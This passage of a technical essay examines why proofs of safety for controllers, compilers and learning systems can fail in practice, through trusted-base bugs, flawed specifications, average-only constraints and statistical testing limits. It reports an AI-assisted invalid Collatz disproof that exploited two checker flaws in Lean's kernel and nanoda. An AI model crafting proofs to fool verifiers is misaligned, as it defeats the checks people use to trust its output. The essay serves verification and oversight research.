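Proponents reply that the world model has to cover only the effects that the specification mentions, in the setting where the system will operate, and that it can allow a range of outcomes where knowledge is lacking. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with observations and hand control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. This is the cart designer's strategy on a larger scale, with a wider disturbance bound and a runtime monitor, and it has the same weaknesses. A very wide range of outcomes may leave no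 provably safe action, and an alarm can come too late for the backup to work.

The research on robots from 2025 and 2026 does not address this debate directly, but it gives some idea of the difficulty. Lützow and colleagues can quantify how well a pendulum model will cover new runs if conditions stay the same. Kushwaha and Biron's method produced a useful filter for a cart with a pole but not for a simulated running robot. The probability attached to their error margin holds only if the controller visits the same kinds of states as in the recordings, which a controller that is still learning generally does not. An advanced AI system would also change its own conditions of use by acting in ways nobody had recorded.

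The proponents' reply is therefore most convincing for narrow settings. The operator of a warehouse cart can record most of the floors, loads and slopes the cart will encounter. For an AI system that writes software or advises people, it is unclear what one would have to record, or how wide the range of outcomes would have to be.

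## Errors in code and tools outside the proof

Even when the model of the cart is right, a program has to carry out the filter's calculation, and a proof covers only part of what makes that program run. The rest is the trusted base: the code, tools and hardware that the proof takes to be correct without proving it. If the cart's filter were a proved program, it would depend on at least these layers:

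- The specification is the formal statement of what the program should do. If it measures the distance to the wall from the middle of the cart, the front bumper can hit the wall although the proof is flawless.
- Unproved modules, such as the code that reads the distance sensor, can pass wrong numbers to the proved code.
- The compiler translates the source code, which the proof is about, into the machine code that the cart runs.
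- The runtime is supporting code that every program in a language relies on, for example to reserve memory.
- The proof checker decides whether the proof is valid.
- The operating system and the hardware execute the result.

According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the checker of the proof language Lean, a theorem about a program requires trust only in the checker, but applying the theorem to the compiled program also requires trust in the compiler. The tools that find a proof, including AI models, don't have to be trusted because the checker verifies what they produce.

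Engineers can replace a tool that the proof doesn't cover, but they always have to trust something else outside the proof. According to slides by the Lean team, SampCert, a proved program that adds random noise to data to protect privacy, uses its own translation tool rather than Lean's compiler, so its users have to trust that tool instead. The newsletter Computer Things adds that a proved program's environment can change long after its release, so verifying it once isn't enough. Rounding in neural networks causes a related problem, because the machine's arithmetic differs from the arithmetic in the proof.

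### The lean-zip test

In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, in Lean and proved theorems about the result, lean-zip. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, presented the main theorem in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). For all data x smaller than about a gigabyte, and at every compression level,

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

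The size limit came from the way the AI built the proof. In a later version of the theorem, the caller can set the limit.

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested the program and reported the result in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan gave the code to Claude, an AI model, after removing the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up early if the files had shown that the code was proved. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which are programs that run software on many randomly altered inputs. In about 19 hours, the fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times, with tools checking for memory errors such as writing past the end of a reserved block. They found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs elsewhere.

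One error was in a module that had no theorems, the one that opens ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of the compressed data that follows, and the module tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number against the file's length. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but 64-bit numbers start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore reserved only 23, and the program could write data past the end of that block. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that point. Lean's release notes (2026) list a fix on 14 April that makes such a request produce an out-of-memory error.

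A malicious archive could trigger both bugs in the same way, because the archive module passed the unchecked number straight to the runtime. Checking that number against the file's length would have protected lean-zip from both, but the runtime bug would still have endangered other programs.

The clean result for the application code is impressive but only indirect evidence about the theorem, because the fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about getting the original data back. When Claude assessed the code, it credited Lean's type system with ruling out the usual memory errors. A Lean program without any theorems might have done nearly as well in this test.

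### Was it a bug in a verified program?

The computer scientist Weissenbacher (2026) disputed the title of Gopinathan's article, arguing that the problems were in unverified code and quoting Gopinathan's own list of memory errors that the test did not find. Repairing the runtime required no change to the theorem or the functions it covers. If a runtime bug counts against a proof, then arguably a faulty processor does too.

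The opposing argument is that users run the whole program, so a crash in the runtime is just as damaging as one in the verified code. A description such as "proved the code correct", which the Lean team's slides used for lean-zip, also doesn't indicate that some modules are excluded. Gopinathan's article blurs the boundary too, calling the tested code "purely the verified code" but later explaining that the archive module was never verified.

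Both sides agree on the facts. The archive bug supports the title better than the runtime bug does, because the archive module belongs to lean-zip and a user would expect the word "proved" to include it. The runtime bug is in a layer that the proof explicitly assumed to be correct. A more precise description would have avoided most of the argument by saying that lean-zip's compression and decompression functions have a proof and its archive module does not.

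### A verified compiler and three distributed systems

Earlier tests of proved software found a similar pattern. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared how the compiled programs behaved. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others.

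The compilers that Yang and colleagues tested included CompCert, which comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program. They found six errors that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the front end, which first reads the C program and was unproved at the time. Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof therefore allowed instructions that the processor could not represent.

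The developers later extended the proof to more of the front end. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues, who found no wrong-code errors in the early 2011 version after about six CPU-years of testing. They also found none of the optimisation bugs they had seen in every other compiler they tested.

CompCert's theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. In later tests, CompCert stopped with an internal error because its developers had missed some cases, according to a comment under *Trust, But Verify*, a post on the blog of John Regehr, one of the 2011 authors. Such an error is annoying for the user but does not contradict the theorem, since the compiler produced no program.

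Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems that coordinate several computers, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the client programs. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. They found none in the proved protocols. Some bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results, so users would have seen failures even though the core of each system worked as proved.

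When a proved program misbehaves, these studies suggest checking the unproved code around it first, because the fault is more likely to be there than in the proof checker. In lean-zip, and in most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found, the problem began where proved and unproved code exchange data.

### False proofs in Lean

A flaw in the proof checker is rarer but could affect any theorem. In Lean, the checker is a small program called the kernel, which checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof of one contradiction, it can be made to accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows logically from a contradiction.

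On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. The kernel accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. Three days later, Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the flaw.

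*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a summary with long extracts from an article by de Moura, explains that Lean's kernel converts some complicated data type definitions into a simpler form before checking them. Some parts of a definition could disappear in the conversion, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could build a definition with an error in those parts and use it to derive a contradiction. The developers proposed a fix within an hour of the report, and Lean's release notes list it in version 4.32.2, dated 28 July.

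An ordinary proof could not run into this problem by accident, because Lean's user-facing part checks definitions before they reach the kernel and catches the error. The false proof bypassed this check by using a program that sent its definition directly to the kernel. Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones that try to mislead the checker. The flaw mattered for malicious proofs, and nothing in the reports suggests that any honest theorem depended on it. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) still recommended that organisations which rely on Lean for security recheck their proofs with a repaired kernel, which is sensible if some of those proofs came from strangers.

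The security company Trail of Bits described a different kind of flaw in September 2026, in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. When a function that cuts a piece out of a text was given a one-byte piece at an enormous position, its logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the entire original. Lean has an optional command that lets a proof use the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits combined the two results to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and used that to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

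Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a flaw in the kernel. The command adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean shows this as an extra axiom when a user checks what a proof depends on. The developers fixed the memory error in the function within about three hours and the remaining disagreement within five days.

This second kind of flaw may matter more for programs in use. A theorem about a program that splits text relies on the program's logical definition, but the user runs the compiled version. If the two differ, the program can give wrong results despite a valid proof, though in this case only for positions that no ordinary text would reach.

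### Why a second checker helps

Several teams have written their own checkers for Lean proofs. Using two of them catches any false proof that exploits a flaw in only one. The Lean team notes in its slides that when two checkers disagree, at least one has a bug that its developers can now find.

This protection failed in the Collatz case. The main alternative checker, nanoda, did not have the kernel's flaw, but a week-old version of it had an unrelated flaw, and the false proof exploited both. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the kernel because its developers had ported that part of the kernel's code.

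Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1, from August 2026, list more flaws that could have led to a false proof. Some of them got past nanoda and others did not:

| Problem in the official checker | Effect of also using nanoda |
|---|---|
| Part of a data type definition escaped checking (July) | Old version fooled by a separate flaw, current version not |
| Wrong test of whether an expression is a logical statement | Also accepted the false proof |
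| Stored results of earlier comparisons affected later ones | Rejected the false proofs |
| A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow | Not affected, because nanoda does not use that runtime |

The second row is the most worrying because two separately written programs accepted the same false proof. The notes also mention errors in old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers. A second checker that uses the same library could repeat those errors, so checkers are less independent the more code and ideas they share.

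Another option is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean, with proofs about parts of it. This work had already exposed one flaw in Lean by the time the paper appeared. It did not prevent the problem with the ported code in July, which shows that the protection depends heavily on which parts the proofs cover.

The Lean team also runs a public comparison of checkers, which covered 36 in late November 2026, some of them variants of one another. The official checker rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test collection, while nine others each accepted between one and six. The collection is useful for catching known mistakes, but a perfect score is little evidence that a checker has no undiscovered flaws. AI models now find such flaws quickly. According to Lean's release notes, a researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol found another kernel flaw shortly before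 the Collatz episode. OpenAI's internal models found the one with the stored comparisons.

### Language models that must follow a format

The gap between a proved method and its code also appears in language models. Programs often need a model's answer in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores data as named fields. A developer describes the permitted fields and values in a schema, which for the cart might require one field called "brake" with a number between 0 and 2.

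A model writes its answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time. In constrained decoding, a program called the decoder works out before each step which tokens could still lead to a valid answer, and sets the probability of all others to zero. Correctness follows by induction, because the empty text can still become a valid answer, and so can the text after each permitted token. If the decoder also lets the model stop only when the answer is complete, every finished answer follows the required format.

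So a compliance rate of 98% looks impossible, but the argument makes assumptions that a real decoder may not meet:

- The answer must finish. If a length limit cuts the model off after the opening bracket and the word "brake", the text is not valid JSON, although every token in it was permitted.
- The decoder's internal rules must match the schema. If the decoder supports number fields but ignores their upper limit, it will allow a braking value of 20.
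- The code must apply the rules correctly to tokens, which often combine several characters and can cross the boundary between two parts of the format.

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) compared six decoding systems on *JSONSchemaBench*, a collection of about 10,000 schemas from real applications. They calculated each system's compliance rate, which is the share of the schemas it accepts for which it produces valid answers. Several systems had rates below 100%.

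A compliance rate that counts only accepted schemas can hide how many a decoder rejects. If a decoder accepts 50 of 100 schemas and produces valid answers for 49, its compliance rate is 98%, but it has served only 49% of the schemas. A decoder that attempts all 100 and succeeds with 90 has a lower compliance rate but is probably more useful. Rejecting a difficult schema is still safer than accepting it and silently ignoring one of its limits, because the developer knows that a rejected schema has no guarantee.

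Full compliance with the schema would not make the cart safe either, because a braking value of 0 is valid even when the cart is about to hit the wall.

### Proving the wrong property

In that example, the decoder works correctly, but the schema is too permissive. This is a specification error, because the program has the property its developers proved, but they wanted a different one. Repairing the code cannot help, since it already meets the specification.

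The usual specification error is a property that is too weak. For example, a cart that never moves satisfies "never go past the wall". Two functions that return all data unchanged satisfy lean-zip's main theorem, although they compress nothing. The theorem also does not cover archives created by other programs, which most people use such a library to open. Lean-zip also passed zlib's existing tests, which presumably cover much of what the theorem leaves out.

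A theorem can also be vacuously true. If its assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, but no real system can meet them. Suppose one part of the cart's specification requires the brakes to deliver at least 2 m/s² and another requires them to deliver at most 1.6 m/s². Lean would accept a proof that such a cart never hits the wall, because no such cart can exist. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, propose separate checks for AI systems that prove theorems: whether the proof is sound, whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, and whether the problem is vacuous. A proof checker can settle only whether the proof is sound.

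Specialists make such mistakes too. De Moura reports that a group verifying Rabia, a method for getting several computers to agree on a result, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification that two separate tools had missed.

As one remedy, de Moura suggests writing a simple, slow program that is obviously correct and proving that the fast one always gives the same result. For the cart, the simple program could simulate full braking from the current state in tiny steps and check whether the cart stops in time. People can review such a program more easily than a page of formulas, but they could still miss an error such as measuring the distance from the wrong end of the cart.

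De Moura also argues that proving exposes hidden assumptions, because a wrong assumption leaves a step that nobody can prove. This works for assumptions that a stated theorem depends on. But no theorem required the archive module to compare the size in the header with the length of the file, so the missing check did not make any proof step fail.

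## Guarantees that permit some violations

Most of the guarantees so far rule out every violation as long as their assumptions hold, but some systems cannot have such a guarantee. Suppose the cart's brakes fail at random in one run out of 1,000. If they fail while the cart is moving towards the wall, no filter can stop it from hitting the wall, so its designer can only prove a limit on how often this happens. Some violations are then expected, and a tester has to check whether their rate exceeds the proven limit.

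### A limit on the probability per run

One kind of theorem limits the probability that a run contains any violation at all:

P(at least one violation in a run) ≤ p.

The limit p is a fixed number, and the randomness comes from whatever changes between runs, such as the starting position, a brake failure or sensor noise.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a limit for a shield, a component that restricts the actions of a learning agent. They first compute the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from each state. The agent starts with a risk allowance of p, and each time it acts, it assigns a new allowance to every possible next state. The average of the new allowances, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the old allowance, and no state may get less than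 its lowest achievable risk.

Suppose the agent's allowance, meaning the probability of a violation it is permitted from its current state onward, is 1%. An action leads to a harmless state with probability 0.9 and to a risky one with probability 0.1. The agent can give the harmless state an allowance of zero and the risky one 10%, because the average allowance, weighted by the probability of each state, is still 1%. Since this average never grows, the probability of a violation over the whole run stays at or below the permitted limit, p.

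In one of the paper's simulations, an agent had to cross a bridge over lava, and 4% of its moves went in a random direction. The paper states that the agent trains with "no constraint violations incurred", but the constraint is a limit, p, of 1% on the probability that an episode ends in the lava. One episode in a hundred could therefore end there without violating the constraint. The proof also assumes that the designer knows the probability of every transition that affects safety, so an agent that slips more often than the model predicts may exceed the limit.

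### A limit on the average

Much of the research on safe trial-and-error learning uses a weaker constraint, called a constrained Markov decision process. Every step t has a cost c_t, for example 1 if the step is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The constraint is

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}] ≤ d

where E is the average over all possible runs, T is the number of steps and d is a fixed budget. The total cost varies randomly from run to run, and the constraint limits only its mean.

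An acceptable mean can therefore hide a few very bad runs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

Most of these agents also exceeded the budget on average, so the figures partly reflect algorithms that failed to meet their own constraint. The average hid a problem most clearly for CPO, an algorithm whose cost on one task averaged 19 overall but 139 in its worst tenth of episodes.

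A limit on the average can imply a limit on the probability if the budget is small enough. Mestres and colleagues choose the costs so that the constraint allows an average of at most δ unsafe steps per run. Every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so the share of such runs is also at most δ. (This is exact only if late steps count as much as early ones, while many learning algorithms give them less weight.)

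The resulting constraint can be much stricter than necessary. If δ is 1% and the cart stays past the wall for 100 steps whenever it overshoots, the constraint allows an overshoot in only one run in 10,000.

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) limits the average of each run's highest cost instead of its total cost. If every unsafe step costs 1, the highest cost is 1 in a run with a violation and 0 in any other run, so its average is exactly the probability of a violation. If the cost measures how far the cart goes past the wall, the same theorem limits only the average of each run's largest overshoot. The paper guarantees the constraint only in expectation, not at every step as the name "state-wise" suggests, and the practical algorithm approximates the update that the theorem covers.

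### Certificates that may be wrong

Often engineers have to estimate these probabilities from recorded runs, which may be unusually favourable by chance. The guarantee then needs a second probability, like the confidence level that Lützow and colleagues gave for their pendulum model:

P_data(P_run(violation) > ε) ≤ β.

In these guarantees, ε bounds the probability that the next run violates the safety requirement, and β bounds the probability that the recorded runs were unrepresentative enough to make that bound wrong. With ε = 1% and β = 0.1%, a company that certifies 1,000 designs from separate recordings should expect at most about one to have a violation probability above 1%, and the certificates do not show which one. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares several methods that give guarantees of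 this form.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, their agent's average cost stays within the budget in every training episode. This average is taken over the runs that the same behaviour could have produced, so the cost of the actual episode can exceed the budget. The agent learns how its surroundings work while it acts. Before each episode, the algorithm draws many models of those surroundings that fit the data so far and looks for a behaviour that meets a tightened cost limit in all of them.

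They describe this as maintaining safety throughout learning, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also say that their agent stays safe during training. But one claim limits average cost, while the other limits the probability of a violation. Suppose every step in lava costs 1 and the budget is 25. An agent that spends 25 steps in lava in every episode meets the average constraint, but its probability of entering lava is 100%, which breaks a 1% limit. An agent that falls into lava in only 1% of episodes but stays there for 1,000 steps meets the probability limit, but its average cost of 10 would exceed a budget of 5.

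The same ambiguity arises with language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), an earlier training method, Safe RLHF, is designed to limit the expected harmfulness of a model's responses but doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. The paper's own method adds a probabilistic guarantee. Even a model that meets this limit can give some very harmful responses, as long as the average is low enough.

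### Testing a probability limit

Suppose a designer has proved that at most 1% of the cart's runs contain a violation, and a tester records 10 violations in 1,000 independent runs. That is consistent with the proof. Even 11 or 12 would be, because the count varies by chance. The tester should ask how probable such a high count would be if the true rate were exactly at the limit. For n runs and a limit p, the probability of k or more violations is

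P(X ≥ k) = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With p = 1% and n = 1,000, the probability of 10 or more violations is about 0.54, and the probability of 18 or more is about 0.014. If the true rate were below 1%, 18 violations would be even less probable.

So 18 violations are fairly strong but not conclusive evidence against the claim, since about one in 70 systems exactly at the limit would produce a result this high by chance. The test can also miss a real problem. If the tester rejects the claim at 16 or more violations, which keeps the risk of a false alarm just below 5%, a system with a true rate of 1.5% still passes 57% of the time.

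An exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval gives the range of true violation rates compatible with an observed count of k violations. The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which k or more violations would have a 2.5% probability, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would. For 10 violations in 1,000 runs, the interval is 0.48% to 1.83%, which includes the proved limit. For 18 violations, it is 1.07% to 2.83%, which lies entirely above the limit.

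The upper end of a confidence interval for the violation rate can serve as a certificate. In Dietrich and colleagues' "holdout method", an engineer tests a finished system on fresh runs and reports the highest violation rate at which the observed number of violations or fewer would still have probability β. With 10 violations in 1,000 runs and β = 5%, the certified rate is about 1.7%.

### Why time steps do not count as separate tests

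These formulas assume that the trials are independent, meaning that a violation in one doesn't make a violation in another more likely. Time steps within a run aren't independent, because a cart that is past the wall at one step will almost certainly be past it at the next.

Suppose a test has 100 runs of 1,000 steps each, and in one run the cart overshoots and stays past the wall for 500 steps. An engineer who treats the 100,000 steps as independent gets a violation rate of 0.5%, with a confidence interval of about 0.46% to 0.55%. That interval is too narrow because all 500 violations come from one overshoot. Counting by runs instead gives a rate of 1%, with an interval of 0.03% to 5.4%.

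The cruise-control study by Zhou and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. With a filter that had no extra margin for prediction errors, violations occurred in 0.323% of time steps. If these steps had been spread independently over episodes of 500 steps, about 80% of episodes would have contained at least one. Only 407 of 2,400 episodes (17%) were unsafe, because the violations were clustered, with roughly ten steps per unsafe episode. The per-step rate doesn't measure this clustering, so it isn't enough to calculate the share of unsafe episodes.

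Whole episodes can be dependent too. Zhou and colleagues ran 12 driving policies from the same 200 starting situations, so one difficult start could cause up to 12 violations. They therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling starting situations, keeping the episodes from each one together, instead of resampling single episodes. In one comparison this narrowed the interval from 17.8 to 30.6 percentage points to 18.9 to 28.9, so ignoring dependence doesn't always make a result look too precise.

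### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past data to build sets that contain the true answer with a chosen average frequency. Suppose the cart's designer has a formula for the stopping distance and wants to know how far off it can be. The designer records 1,000 stops, called the calibration data, and notes for each one how far the cart went beyond the predicted distance. The 901st smallest of these errors, say 6 cm, becomes the allowance. The next stop will then exceed the prediction by at most 6 cm with a probability of at least 90%:

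P(next error ≤ allowance) ≥ 1 − α, with α = 10%.

This follows from the ranking argument that gave 1 in 501 for the cart's disturbances, because 901 of the 1,001 equally likely ranks are within the allowance.

Both the next stop and the calibration data are random in this formula. As *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out, calibration sets that give low coverage can be offset by others that give high coverage. A designer who calibrates once and uses the same allowance for years gets only one of these sets.

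*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the distribution of the coverage that one calibrated system achieves. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, it is a Beta(901, 100) distribution. Its mean is 90%, and the variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,002) ≈ 0.0095,

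or about 1 percentage point. Roughly one calibration in seven leads to a true coverage below 89%, so a coverage of 89% does not refute the guarantee.

Testing on a limited number of new stops adds more variation, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains. With 1,000 test stops, the combined standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points. A measured coverage of 86% would be three standard deviations too low, which would suggest a bug or a change in conditions.

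If the designer needs a guarantee for this particular cart, the allowance has to be larger. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) raises the target by √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of calibration points and β is the accepted risk that the coverage falls short. For N = 1,000 and β = 1%, the designer would aim for 94.8% to be 99% confident of at least 90% coverage. The formula is simple but overestimates the increase needed. A target of about 92% would be enough according to the exact Beta distribution.

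The designer also has to choose the target before looking at the results. Dietrich and colleagues criticise an earlier paper for counting the violations in the calibration data and then setting α from that count. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) seems to have the same gap, as its proof sets α to (k + 1)/(N + 1), where k is the number of unsafe runs among N. The holdout method allows k to depend on the data and gives the same numerical bound on the violation probability, so the paper could keep its bound with a different proof.

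### Coverage is not the same as safety

A coverage guarantee can be correct even if all the failures occur in the same conditions. Suppose 90% of the cart's runs are on dry floors and 10% are on wet ones. An allowance that is always large enough on dry floors and never large enough on wet ones has 90% coverage, but that guarantee is of no use to a driver on a wet floor.

High coverage of single steps also does not ensure that whole runs stay within the limit. In a separate check by Zhou and colleagues, 97% of one-step prediction errors were within the calibrated limit, above the 90% target. But none of the 120 episodes of 500 steps stayed within the limit throughout. Nearly all the large errors occurred while the car in front was braking or accelerating, because the predictions were calculated as if that car's speed were constant. When the episodes lasted only 100 steps, 47.5% stayed within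 the limit, probably because the car in front had not yet braked in half of them.

Even so, 79% of the 500-step episodes were safe, because many errors beyond the limit cause no violation. A tester therefore has to measure prediction errors and violations separately.

### A privacy guarantee refuted by measurement

Measurements have also refuted probabilistic claims. The best-known example comes from differential privacy, which limits how much the output of a program can reveal about any one person's data. A randomised program M satisfies it if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and for every set A of possible outputs,

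P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ.

The random part is the noise that M adds. A small ε means strong privacy, because the output looks almost the same with and without the person's record.

An auditor can test this claim by trying to guess from the output which dataset the program used. If the claim is true, the rate of correct "this record was included" guesses can be at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, plus δ. A statistically reliable excess over this limit refutes the claim.

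Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a program that trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 networks on the normal dataset and another 100,000 with one mislabelled image added. They guessed "included" whenever a network's error on that image was below a threshold. The program's developers claimed ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so the rates of "included" guesses for the two groups should have differed by a factor of at most slightly more than 1.23. They guessed "included" for 4,922 of the networks trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it.

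Exact binomial intervals put one true rate at no less than 4.491% and the other at no more than 0.274%, which implies ε > 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. The auditors estimated that 1,000 networks, taking about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. They chose the image and the threshold using separate networks, which they then discarded, because choosing and testing an attack on the same data biases the result in the auditor's favour.

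The error was in the code. The algorithm limits how strongly each example can influence the network and adds noise in proportion to that limit. The code divided the limit by the batch size, 4,096, although an earlier step had already accounted for it, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise.

Later audits became more sensitive. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) examined a faulty implementation with a claimed ε of 1.27 and showed that the true value was above 35. It also detected a much smaller error, where the noise was slightly too weak and the true ε was 1.57. The method in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) caught a known bug at every privacy level tested, while an earlier method missed it when the claimed ε was large. *SnapAudit* (2025) describes an easily overlooked mistake in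 which a program passes the noise variance to a function that expects the standard deviation. This breaks the guarantee when the intended standard deviation is below 1, because the program adds too little noise. When it is above 1, the program adds too much noise and only loses accuracy.

In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) found 13 privacy violations in an audit of 12 open-source libraries. Their main method, which needs no large sample, runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, with the same random numbers, and forces the noise-adding functions to return the same outputs both times. If anything else in the program changes, private data has leaked past the noise. The method also checks whether the inputs to those functions differ by more than the program assumes. In one library, certain settings reduced the noise to zero, so the program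 released the true value.

Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. They found none in several other libraries, including OpenDP and JAX Privacy, but they say this does not prove those libraries correct. An audit covers only the datasets and program paths tested, and it may miss a fault that appears in 0.01% of runs.

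## What test results add to a proof

A single violation contradicts an absolute guarantee, though it may be consistent with a proved limit on the violation rate. Suppose the cart comes with a proof that it never passes the wall, but it does so once in a million runs. If the tester confirms that the event is real and breaks the property in the theorem, then the guarantee does not cover this cart with these settings in these conditions, however rare the violation is.

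The theorem may still be true when a test shows a violation. If the brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s², it is still true that a cart with 2 m/s² of braking stops in time. The method may also still be useful, as Kim's filter was in the crowd simulation.

### What a clean test shows

If a cart's true violation rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate:

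p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%, which is far weaker than the proof's claim of zero. A cart that hits the wall in one run out of 200 would complete 300 runs without a violation 22% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

Many systems need failure rates that low because they operate for so long. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, give the example of an airliner type that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. If a critical program fails on one flight in ten million, the chance that it never fails is 70%. If a system is installed in a million cars that make three billion trips in total, a failure rate of one in a billion trips leaves a 5% chance of no failure.

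They therefore add the probability that the program has no faults at all, P_perf:

P(no failure in T runs) = P_perf + (1 − P_perf) × P(no failure in T runs, if faulty).

The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the first stays the same. If P_perf is 90%, the chance of a failure-free lifetime is at least 90%, however long it is.

### The probability of perfection

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops this idea for systems with a backup. It starts from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, with a required failure rate of at most one in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and so simple that its designers might have made no mistakes. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where perfect means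 that it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates.

A proof is evidence that a system is perfect, but it doesn't guarantee this, because the formal specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider it credible that a simple, thoroughly analysed system has a probability of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 of being imperfect.

Suppose the cart's ordinary controller fails to brake in one run out of 1,000, and a simple proved filter behind it has a 1% probability of being imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The cart then hits the wall only if the controller fails and the filter is imperfect. Whether the filter is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether the controller will fail in a given run. We can therefore multiply the two probabilities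 to get one in 100,000. This calculation would not work for two ordinary controllers, because both might fail in the same difficult situations. Littlewood and Rushby also add an allowance for errors that affect both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. An allowance of one in 100,000 would double the total to two in 100,000.

Tests can raise or lower the probability of perfection. Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 0.5 that all the assumptions of the cart's proof hold, and expects a violation rate of 1% per run if they don't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after n clean runs is

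0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ).

For n = 300, 0.99ⁿ is about 0.049, and the probability that all the assumptions hold rises to 0.95. One confirmed violation reduces that probability to zero, because a cart that meets all the proof's assumptions cannot produce a violation.

The result after 300 clean runs depends on both of the engineer's starting numbers:

| Starting probability that all assumptions hold | Violation rate otherwise 1% | Otherwise 0.1% | Otherwise 0.01% |
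|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

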